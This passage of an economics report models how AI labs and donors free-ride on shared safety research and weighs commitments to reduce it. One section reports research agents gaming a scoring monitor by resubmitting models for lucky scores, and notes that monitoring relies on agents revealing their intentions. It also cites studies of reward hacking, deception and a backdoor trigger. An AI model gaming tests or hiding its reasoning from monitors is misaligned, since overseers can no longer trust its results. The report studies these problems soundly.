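Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. In their model, only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival. A firm that abandons joint pacing can therefore build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices.

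If the hazard is too low to make pacing worthwhile, the lag makes no difference. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, joint pacing is an equilibrium at every lag. At hazards between these two levels, joint pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. Joint racing is a possible outcome at every lag.

How long firms can hide their progress before pacing fails can be very sensitive to the speed of safety progress, g. In the example above, with a hazard of 11% a year and g = 0.5, pacing survives if firms can hide their progress for up to about eight months. If g rises to 0.6, the limit rises to more than three years. (Both figures are the author's own calculations from the paper's formula.) When safety progresses faster, a firm that races in secret gains a smaller lead each month and gives up larger profits from pacing.

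Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators observe their internal progress. In a second model, more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can stop developing but can't start again, and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. Each also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops.

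If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection of a rival's stop can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Each firm then does better by waiting to learn whether its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium, because each firm can count on its rival to respond quickly when it stops.

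Waiting for the other firm to stop resembles free-riding on safety research. In both cases, each firm wants the lower risk but would rather its rival acted first to reduce it.

### If the labs paid for safety themselves

The rest is the author's own sketch, which adds the missing decision to both models. In Gan's game, letting the labs choose their safety share is not enough. Serving customers earns them nothing in the payoff formula, so they would move that computing power into safety research. The model must also make a lab give up something that counts toward its payoff when it contributes.

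Suppose, then, that three labs can each pay to add to a stock of knowledge that protects all of them, and hold their speeds fixed for the moment. Let H be the cumulative hazard over the takeoff period, so that the probability of survival is e^(−H). A small addition to G at the start lowers H in proportion. Per unit of knowledge, the probability of survival rises by

H × e^(−H).

A lab that would lose W in a catastrophe values the unit at W × H × e^(−H). A planner would multiply the same probability, H × e^(−H), by the losses of all three labs and everyone else. If the public would lose nine times as much as the three labs combined, each lab counts one thirtieth of the benefit, so ordinary static free-riding is severe.

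Whether dynamic crowding-out adds to it depends on how the value of the next unit changes as the stock grows.

| Probability of catastrophe before the addition | Gain in the probability of survival per unit of knowledge, H × e^(−H) |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.35 |
| 63% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 |

When the risk is above 63%, a rival's contribution makes the next one slightly more valuable, because a single safeguard is worth little to a lab that will probably not survive anyway. Below 63%, each contribution makes the next one less valuable. Labs that start from a 75% risk might therefore encourage one another's contributions at first and crowd them out later, while labs that start from 25% would crowd them out from the beginning.

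If labs can also change their speed, a lab that adds to the stock has to expect its rivals to go faster. In Gan's calibration, faster development across the industry cancels about 30% of a safety gain. The contributor's own acceleration doesn't count as a loss to it, because it had already chosen the speed at which the gains and dangers of going slightly faster balance. The other two labs cause two thirds of the offset, so the contributor loses roughly 20% of the benefit.

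Applying this figure to the earlier contribution game with three labs gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Suppose each unit of the stock brings a contributor only 80% of its former benefit. At a stock of 75, the lifetime value of one more unit falls from 5 to 4, and the Markov steady state falls from 75 to about 72. This loss adds to the larger one from rivals who cut their safety work, and it would remain even if rivals couldn't cut that work, for instance because a regulator set a minimum.

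The 20% is uncertain because it comes from a scenario in which every lab's safety improves at once and permanently. It also assumes that the only benefit of knowledge is a lower hazard. If the contributor could profit from the faster race, it would lose less.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, paying for safety would mean paying to raise g, the speed of safety. With a constant hazard, the racing payoff does not depend on g, so a firm that expects both firms to keep racing gains nothing from raising it. In the earlier example with a 6% hazard, that payoff is 9.1 at any g. Once g reaches 0.7, pacing becomes an equilibrium, and above 0.85 racing stops being one. If both firms switched from racing to pacing at that point, each firm's payoff would rise from 9.1 to 12.5, a gain of 3.4 times the first year's profits.

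This means the firms benefit from faster safety progress only once g is high enough. Suppose that raising g from 0.5 to just above 0.85 costs 5 in total. The two firms would gain 3.4 each, or 6.8 together, so the project is worth doing, but neither would do it alone. Each may contribute if it expects the other to, but not otherwise. A contribution that raises g only to 0.6 achieves nothing unless further contributions raise it above 0.85.

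If the hazard grew with the distance above the threshold, the value of safety progress would change less abruptly. Faster safety progress would then reduce the danger even during a race, so a racing firm would have some reason to pay for it.

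## Who waits when contributors differ and later research may be cheaper?

Most of the models so far assume that contributors are identical and that research costs the same every year. Neither assumption fits AI safety well. Donors differ in how much they care and how long they are willing to wait, and AI systems have begun to do some of the research, which could make it much cheaper. Even a planner would put off work that is about to become cheaper, so a lab that waits is free-riding only if it waits longer than the planner would.

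### How long would a planner wait?

Suppose that three labs could all use the same set of tests, and that having it is worth 5 a year to each of them indefinitely. Building it costs 100 today, and the price falls by about a third each year (a continuous rate of 40%). The interest rate is 10%. (The example is the author's own.) Putting the work off saves interest on the price c and lets the price fall further. Together these savings are worth (0.1 + 0.4) × c a year, but the labs go without the tests in the meantime. The planner builds when the lost benefit catches up with the saving:

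3 × 5 = (0.1 + 0.4) × c.

This happens after 3.0 years, when the price has fallen to 30. A lab that expects to pay alone counts only its own benefit of 5, so it waits 5.8 years, until the price has fallen to 10.

Even then, each lab would rather another lab built the tests. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each chooses at random when to build, and the tests appear after 7.7 years on average. About three of those years are efficient delay. Nearly three more arise because each lab ignores the benefit to the others, and nearly two because each hopes another will build first.

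If the price did not fall, the planner would build at once because the benefit of 15 a year exceeds the interest of 10, but no lab would ever build alone because its own benefit is only 5. The falling price makes the planner wait, but it also eventually makes it worthwhile for a lab to pay.

Depreciation gives a planner another reason to wait. If knowledge loses value continuously at 20% a year, a method keeps only about 37% of its value after five years, so it is better to develop it close to when people need it.

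### When one contributor cares more

In Fershtman and Nitzan's game, unequal contributors can sustain a larger stock than equal ones. The table shows this report's own calculation for two contributors, using the earlier numbers. In the second row, one contributor values the stock nine times as highly as the other, but their combined valuation is the same as in the first row.

| | Open-loop stock | Markov stock | Yearly contributions | Combined yearly payoff in the Markov steady state |
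|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal valuations | 76.9 | 70.6 | 7.1 and 7.1 | 864 |
| One cares nine times as much | 76.9 | 75.0 | 14.1 and 0.9 | 838 |

The open-loop stock depends only on the combined valuation. The Markov stock also depends on how that valuation is divided, because the contributor who cares most is little affected by the other's reaction. This main contributor loses only 6% of the lifetime value of a unit to that reaction, since the other gives little and so has little to withdraw. The minor contributor loses 44%, because the main one cuts back sharply whenever the stock grows.

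Most of the loss from dynamic free-riding disappears, but the contributors are worse off in total. Each unit of work costs more the more a contributor does in a year, so one contributor doing 94% of the work pays about twice what two would pay together if they shared it. If the cost per unit were constant, there would be an equilibrium in which the contributor that cares most does all the work.

The larger stock is also more fragile. If the main contributor left, the other would sustain a stock of only 25, compared with 62.5 if one of two equal contributors left.

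*A new public goods' game*, a study of climate investment, also finds that total investment rises when contributors differ more in patience and in economic size. Its model combines the choice of a financial portfolio with contributions to a public good, so it supports the direction of the result here but not the numbers.

Coefficient Giving supplied over 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025, so this funding is closer to the second row than the first. A small donor has good reason to ask whether the large one would have paid anyway. The large donor has less reason to worry about this, but the field depends heavily on its continued interest.

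### When one contributor is more patient

Two donors can also care equally about a cause but disagree about when to spend. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies two funders with different discount rates. Each has a fixed budget for the same public good, earns interest on unspent money, and chooses only when to spend. Neither can keep the money for itself, so ordinary free-riding cannot occur, and any waiting comes from their disagreement about timing.

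In equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. If both commit to their plans at the start, and benefits grow with the logarithm of yearly spending, the impatient funder's money runs out at

t = ln(1 + R) / δ(H), where R = B(H)δ(H) / [B(L)δ(L)].

Here B is a budget and δ is a discount rate (in the rest of the report, δ is depreciation). H refers to the impatient funder and L to the patient one. Trammell finds that when the funders can watch each other and adjust, the only change to the formula is that R is multiplied by e^(δ(L)/δ(H) − 1), which is less than 1, so the money runs out sooner.

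If the budgets are equal and the discount rates are 20% and 5% a year, the impatient funder spends everything in 5.3 years, compared with 8.0 under fixed plans. Total spending falls by about half on the day the patient funder takes over. The impatient funder spends faster because it knows the patient one will cover the later years. The patient funder would prefer a slower start, but it cannot recover money the other has already spent.

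The dynamic game has other equilibria, including efficient ones in which the funders return to this pattern if either breaks the agreement. Trammell singles out the pattern because it is the only equilibrium that resembles play in games with a long but finite horizon.

Funders with the same values can have discount rates this far apart if their forecasts differ. A funder who thinks there is a 20% chance each year of reaching the point after which safety spending is useless will plan much like one who discounts at 20%. Two donors who differ only in their forecasts could therefore divide the years between them in this way.

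The patient funder gains a great deal from being allowed to wait. With the same discount rates, suppose it holds only 10% of the money and a rule makes both funders spend 20% of their remaining money each year. By the author's own calculation from Trammell's formulas, the patient funder would give up more than 99% of its budget to be free of the rule. If it were free of the rule and kept its whole budget, it would wait about 16 years, until the other funder had almost nothing left.

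This extreme figure depends on an endless future and on a formula in which a year with almost no spending is a disaster. But Trammell proves more generally that the cost of a minimum spending rate approaches the patient funder's entire budget as that funder's share of the money approaches zero. American law already requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year.

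In this model, a patient donor eventually spends everything on the cause, even though saving for a decade while others pay can look like free-riding. The model leaves out how knowledge accumulates, because it assumes that each year's spending brings benefits only in that year. Research that lasts would still be useful in the years the patient donor cares about, which gives that donor a reason to start earlier.

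### Which work should come early?

So far, units of research have differed only in price and date. Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the right time for research also depends on the kind of work. The main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing a distant threat clearly enough to know what will help. Someone could spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

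Ord names four kinds of work or circumstance that favour an early start:

- Course setting, because a change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement, such as training, because people can use the skills for longer.
- Growth, such as recruiting others. An hour spent on this early could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth, where each stage must be complete before the next can begin, as in building a skyscraper floor by floor.

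He is least certain about serial depth, since the business examples he knows suggest starting only a couple of years ahead. He guesses that direct research done when he wrote could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

He therefore recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more direct research. The recommendation relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his own schedule the balance should now be shifting towards direct research. Shorter forecasts would have made the shift come earlier.

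Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replies that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for direct work. Many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives late, but only those working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. If returns diminish, a unit of work also does more good if AI arrives soon, because less work will be done in total.

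The paper compares AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. It assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of one more unit is proportional to 1 divided by that total. The value of work aimed at the early scenario, relative to the late one, is then the product of three ratios:

- how likely the early scenario is compared with the late one (median estimate 0.22)
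- how well today's work fits the early scenario compared with the late one (1.5)
- how much work the late scenario will receive in total compared with the early one (10).

The estimates came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so extra work on the less likely early scenario was worth about three times as much. But the group was small, and individual estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt notes that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

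A second version of the model assumes that work today attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in the total persists. The result then depends only on the first ratio and on how much work each scenario has already received. It is 0.66, which favours the late scenario.

In the first version, others do the same amount whatever one contributor adds (φ′ = 0). In the second, they do more (φ′ > 0). Neither version covers a negative φ′, where others do less. In the earlier three-contributor example, the others' reactions offset an added unit at a rate of 0.2 a year. Ignoring depreciation, 55% of the unit would remain after three years and 14% after ten. Dynamic crowding-out therefore adds to the case for work aimed at early deadlines, because others have less time to offset it.

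### A deadline that might come first

This example, again constructed for this report, combines falling prices, an uncertain deadline and free-riding. Three labs can buy safety knowledge now at a price of 1 per unit, or wait a few years until it is cheaper. There is a 20% chance that the deadline comes first, in which case only knowledge already bought counts. Following Cotton-Barratt, each lab's benefit is 30 times the logarithm of the total stock, so a 1% increase in the stock is worth about 0.3 to each lab.

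A unit bought now has two benefits. If the deadline comes early, there is more knowledge in time. If it does not, the labs can buy one unit less later. When later research costs 1/m per unit, the planner spends

X = 0.2 × 90 / (1 − 0.8/m)

now. If each lab takes the others' plans as fixed, 30 replaces 90. If the labs respond to the stock, each also knows that all three will spend less later if it buys more today. The buyer then receives only a third of the later saving, and 0.8/(3m) replaces 0.8/m.

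| Later price as a share of today's | Spent now by the planner | Spent now if labs take one another's plans as fixed | Spent now if labs respond to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 90 | 30 | 8.2 |
| Half | 30 | 10 | 6.9 |
| A quarter | 22.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| A tenth | 19.6 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Suppose the later price is a quarter of today's and the labs spend 6.4. That is almost 84 less than the 90 that would be right if prices never fell. Of this gap, 67.5 is efficient delay, 15 comes from static free-riding, and about 1 comes from dynamic free-riding.

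If later research is no cheaper, there is no efficient delay. Static free-riding then accounts for 60 and dynamic free-riding for almost 22. Today's purchases save the other labs a lot of money in that case, and the buyer receives none of those savings. When later research is very cheap, there is little left to save. (The table covers only spending before the price falls. Research that is cheap at every date makes dynamic free-riding larger relative to the static kind, as an earlier example showed.)

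The planner spends at least 18 now no matter how cheap later research becomes, because there is a 20% chance that it will arrive too late.

### Research that machines can do

If safety research becomes much cheaper, automation is the most likely reason. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct bad behaviour in a model. The study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, covers ten alignment failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

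For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score on three to five public tests of that failure. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions, and an evaluator rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

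A method's score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The improvements generally carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

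For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research (2.5 years on average) proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the humans each submitted a single idea and could not test and improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The comparison still shows that agents can search many methods very cheaply. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At those rates, a human proposal cost up to $1,200, and five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 (the author's arithmetic).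 The $4 covers only the use of Claude, not the training chips or the work of choosing and validating the tests.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, but other inputs seemed to matter. In a trial on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with a literature review and 20.7% without one. Removing the forum where they shared results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so Chen and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

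In automated research on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. If this pattern holds, published research makes automated research more productive, and the exponent θ in the knowledge-production formula is positive. The agents would then have less published research to build on if all the labs waited for research to become cheaper.

The study offers much less evidence about research on stronger models. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version had closed 65% of the gap on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. The test covered only the same ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

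Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as the problems get harder. Researchers can make hundreds of attempts when an experiment takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and each attempt would then take far longer. Capability research gets feedback more easily, so it could advance faster than safety research. Later safety research would become cheaper, but perhaps not as fast as the need for it grows.

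### Should a planner wait for it?

Falling prices are one reason to wait. Another is that some research may be impossible until stronger models exist, because results from weak systems may not apply to much stronger ones. More capable systems could also do the research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, describes this as an argument people make for it. For work of this kind, delay is part of an efficient plan. But that justifies building the stronger systems sooner only if progress in safety depends on them so heavily that extra time without them is of little use.

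One reason not to wait is that nobody knows the deadline. In the example, a 20% chance of an early deadline is enough to justify spending 18 or more now. Another reason is that some experiments must be done in sequence. If each has to run for weeks before the next can start, even a thousand agents cannot shorten the sequence.

Waiting also assumes people will be able to tell whether automated research is correct. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt this, even for agents not trying to sabotage the work. They distinguish tasks with a clear test of success from tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. The second kind includes working out what an honesty test implies about a far more capable system and combining many results into one estimate of risk.

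Training agents on human approval may leave mainly the errors that human reviewers miss. Because the agents share training data and internal parameters, they may also make similar errors, so a hundred agreeing studies may be little better evidence than one. Later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests partly to avoid this problem. Even so, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by luck. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but the check relied heavily on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic says future models may not do this.

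Distrust of later research works much like an early deadline in the example. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the cheap later research is worthless and nobody notices. The probability that only today's purchases count then rises from 20% to 40%. With later research at a quarter of today's price, the planner's spending doubles from 22.5 to 45 and the labs' spending doubles from 6.4 to 12.9, so the absolute gap between them widens. The example understates the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, because false confidence could lead people to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

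The best plan is probably to postpone some kinds of work and not others. AI agents are already good at improving scores on reliable tests, so a planner would leave much of that work until it is cheaper. They can't do this where no test exists, so tests for new failures are worth developing now, although they will need replacing as models improve. Methods for checking automated research are more urgent still, because the value of the cheap research depends on them.

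A lab that says it is waiting for better tools may be waiting efficiently or leaving the work to others. Its current spending alone isn't enough to tell which, but its reserves are more informative. When the later price is a quarter of today's, the planner in the example spends 22.5 now and plans to spend about 84 later, so a lab that is waiting efficiently should be setting aside money, staff or computing power for the work it has postponed.

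OpenAI's earlier plan illustrates the difference. The company intended to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and promised the team responsible 20% of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company never kept the promise.

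## Which commitments would reduce the extra free-riding?

Dynamic free-riding occurs only when contributors can see that the stock has grown and are free to give less as a result. In the example with three labs, that freedom accounts for 8.3 of the 18.75 units by which their stock falls short of the planner's. A commitment recovers those units only if it stops a lab from cutting back later or gives the lab a reason not to. Promises about other things, such as audits, may be worth having, but they do not reduce this loss.

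### Binding contributions for years ahead

The most direct remedy is a contract that fixes each lab's contributions in advance. If all three labs sign one and each chooses the plan that is best for itself, the stock settles at the open-loop level of 83.3 instead of 75. If the stock starts at zero, the contracts recover a little over half of the payoff the labs would otherwise lose relative to the planner. To reach the planner's 93.75, the labs would also have to set the amounts together.

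It would also take more enforcement. If two labs have signed for the open-loop amount of 5.56 units a year, the third does best by giving 5.56 as well, so it hardly needs a contract. If two have signed for the planner's 6.25, the third does best by giving about 4.7, and the stock settles at 85.9. (The calculations here and below that extend the three-lab example are the author's own.)

A single lab can also gain by binding itself. Suppose it promises to keep giving its current 5 units a year, whatever happens to the stock. The other two no longer expect it to cut back when they contribute, so they raise their own contributions to about 5.3 and the stock rises to 77.9. All three labs are better off. But raising the promise from 5 to 6.25 adds only another 1.8 units to the stock, compared with 6.25 if the others did not respond. The others give less because the lab gives more, which is ordinary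 free-riding, and a long contract does not reduce it. If the lab chose its own pledge with the long run in mind, it would promise only about 3.6, and the stock would be barely higher than with no pledge.

Contracts also end, so the next table assumes that the labs start from a stock of 75, commit for a fixed number of years, and expect to go back to adjusting their contributions to the stock afterwards.

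| Length of the commitment | Yearly contribution of each at the start | Highest stock reached | Yearly contribution of each at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 75 | 5 |
| 1 year | 5.7 | 75.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 years | 6.5 | 80.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 years | 6.5 | 82.8 | 4.5 |
| Permanent | 6.5 | 83.3 | 5.6 |

A one-year promise has almost no effect. Under a five-year promise, the stock of safety knowledge peaks after a little over three years and then declines, because each lab plans from the start for the others to respond to knowledge added in the last year by soon contributing less.

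Bård Harstad's *Climate Contracts* (2012) describes a related problem in climate treaties. In its model, countries can agree on emissions but cannot write their investments in clean technology into the treaty. They invest too little if the treaty is short or close to expiry, because a country with better technology will face tougher demands at the next negotiation. Harstad proposes making short treaties more ambitious and renegotiating them before they expire. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016), also by Harstad, shows that short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement.

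If an AI company expects a future law to set its minimum safety spending in proportion to what it already spends, it has a reason to keep spending low until the law passes. A rule that applied one standard to all companies would not create this incentive.

### Paying contributors to keep going

A government could instead pay labs for each unit they contribute. The example shows why Yanase found the right payment simple under open-loop strategies and complicated under Markov ones. The payment has to cover the part of the marginal cost that a lab would not cover itself. As a share of that cost, it is

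1 − (r + δ) / (n × [r + δ − (n − 1)φ′]).

If the labs do not react to the stock, φ′ is zero and the formula becomes 1 − 1/n. The government then only needs to know the number of labs, and with three labs it pays two thirds. With the straight-line Markov rule, φ′ is −0.1 and the government's share rises to 80%. If contributing costs a tenth as much, the labs react more sharply and the share rises to 91%.

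A government that used the simple rule when the labs were watching the stock would end up with 90.6 units instead of 93.75. The error is modest, and the result is still much better than with no subsidy. The case for an exact subsidy is weak anyway, since nobody has measured φ′ among AI developers.

Matching funds are a subsidy, and they help less than one might expect. Suppose a donor adds one unit for every unit the labs contribute. The stock rises from 75 to 88.6, but each lab cuts its own contribution from 5 units a year to about 3. If the donor gave the same amount each year unconditionally, the stock would reach 86.1. The match does only slightly better because it also lets labs fill a gap later with smaller contributions of their own, which gives them more reason to leave it open.

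Matching works much better among the labs themselves. If all three sign a rule requiring equal contributions at all times, a lab that cuts back knows that the other two will too. Each lab is in effect choosing one level for all three, and since the labs are identical, each prefers the planner's level. This removes ordinary free-riding as well as the dynamic kind. The result depends heavily on the labs being alike. A lab that cared little about safety would want a low common level, and a lab that cared a lot would then have given up its freedom to contribute more.

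Milestone payments work differently, by making some of the benefit arrive only on completion. In the earlier two-lab example, a funder could get the labs to complete the 32-unit project they had turned down by adding about 2.1 to each lab's reward of 15. This promise would not help if each lab expected the other never to start. In that case, the funder could pay for the early stages directly until the remaining work was small enough for either lab to finish alone.

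Real milestones also need a test of success that labs cannot game. Such a test is realistic for working evaluation software, but much harder to design for a claim that a training method makes very capable models honest.

### What should labs disclose?

Secrecy would make labs hold back less in response to the stock, but it would also destroy most of the benefit of sharing. If three labs shared nothing, each would maintain its own stock of 62.5 units by adding 12.5 a year. Three labs that share and free-ride on one another have a common stock of 75 units, and each adds only 5 a year. Visibility also helps when a project yields benefits only on completion, and the better equilibria of the contribution game depend on it.

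The effect of disclosure on free-riding depends on which facts labs disclose. If labs can see a published estimate of how much useful safety knowledge exists, each has a reason to slow its own safety work when the estimate rises. Published records of each lab's safety spending do not by themselves show that the problem is nearly solved, and commitments to contribute cannot work without them, because a lab that missed its target would go unnoticed.

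Checking spending is not simple either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce several proposed rules. The AI Futures Project's example of a compute floor reserves at least 70% of a lab's computing power for customers and at least 25% for published safety research. To enforce it, a regulator must see how the lab classifies its computing power. A lab could label work that mainly improves its products as safety research, and the requirement to publish only partly limits this. A cap on monthly risk is even harder to enforce, because outside assessors would have to estimate the danger itself.

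A legal minimum contribution also changes the effect of disclosure, because labs can no longer respond to a rise in the stock by giving less than the minimum. In the three-lab example, a minimum of 5 units a year, the amount each lab already gives, would raise the stock from 75 to about 78 if the labs keep to smooth rules. Each lab knows that the others cannot drop below 5 as the stock grows, so it becomes willing to give slightly more. Irreversible contributions raised the stock in Battaglini and colleagues' model for the same reason. A minimum of 6.25 would produce the planner's stock, but a regulator would have to know the right number.

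### What exists at the end of 2026

The most prominent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of these measures. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document sets up no common auditor and no single testing method.

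None of these commitments requires a company to spend a set amount on safety research. The closest to a shared contribution is a promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Controls and audits cost money and lower the risk from a company's own models, which benefits everyone. But a company that has met its audit obligations can still cut its published research as soon as a rival publishes more.

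The timetable that followed has the same focus. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will aim to meet by the same January date. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, which is an improvement on a statement of principles. The minimum standards could include a spending floor, though nothing in the reported terms suggests that anyone plans to add one.

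According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose provisions on risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation are also rules about a company's own conduct.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further in their public statements, agreeing that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could make it harder to hide a lead, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities. Embedding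 evaluators does not commit either company to any research, but the evaluators could verify a research commitment if the companies made one. They would be able to see how the companies use their computing power.

OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power, which it reportedly never kept, shows why verification matters. Outsiders had no means to check the promise and no right to enforce it. The promise was also weak because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by that date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a company's total grew at that speed, 20% of what it had on the day of the promise would be 1.25% of what it had two years later. A promise to spend a share of each year's computing power would avoid this problem.

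Pooled funds are easier to trust because contributors have already handed over the money. The British-led alignment fund has £27 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs an AI Safety Fund for independent research, which it announced in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Both funds are small compared with the roughly $1.8 billion that philanthropists may give in 2026, and neither requires anyone to contribute again once the money runs out.

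### Proposals that would bind more tightly

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wants competing labs to cooperate by testing one another's models, reporting incidents to one another, pooling computing power for safety work, or building shared models for testing. Of these, a contract to pool computing power for several years would come closest to a joint plan, which is the only arrangement in the basic game that reaches the planner's stock without outside money. The obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm customers. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter cooperation, and proposes legislation and official guidance to create safe harbours.

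This fear now has some basis, since Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement to go slower restricts what companies sell, so it is much more exposed to such a claim than an agreement to fund research that anyone can use. This is a reason to keep the two agreements separate and to start with the one on research.

Compulsory insurance could replace the voluntary contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Insurers can fund safety research, and some in other industries have. A mutual that covered every major developer would consider all their losses when deciding what to fund, as a planner for the industry would. It would collect premiums every year,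 so a member could not stop paying because the stock of safety knowledge had grown.

There are serious doubts about insurance. It can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for accidents. The paper lists cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, and its author works for a company that insures AI. Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm they wouldn't have to pay for, such as losses beyond the limits of their policies or a disaster so large that nobody would be left to claim.

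Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to also release, within one to three months, a small, open model trained on the same data. The small model would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the internal numbers a model learns) as the large one. If a lab refused, regulators could fine it or suspend its future releases. Outside researchers would use the small models to develop safety methods that the lab could then apply to the large one.

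This proposal is unusually well suited to reducing the extra free-riding. Each new frontier model triggers a new contribution however much knowledge already exists, so the labs' obligation does not fall as the stock grows, and the new contributions replace the part of the stock that new models make obsolete. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost at only about $93,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That pays for a research tool, but somebody else still has to pay for the research.

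The results are less certain to carry over to the largest models than the proposal implies. In one experiment it cites, researchers found a way to disable a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then transferred the method to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. Frontier models are far larger. The proposal's authors all work at Martian, an AI company.

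| Measure | Does it commit future safety contributions? | Who enforces it? | Money or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No, only controls and audits | The companies' boards and the auditors they hire | No amount set |
| Embedded evaluators | No, but they could verify such a commitment | Each company | No research budget |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | Yes, on paper | Nobody outside the company | 20% of computing power secured by then |
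| UK-led alignment fund | Only through grants already made | The government, as funder | £27 million |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | Only money already given | The members | Just over $10 million at its launch |
| Pooled safety computing (proposal) | Yes, if a contract says so | The labs, subject to antitrust law | Not specified |
| Compulsory mutual insurer (proposal) | Yes, through premiums | The law that requires the insurance | Depends on premiums |
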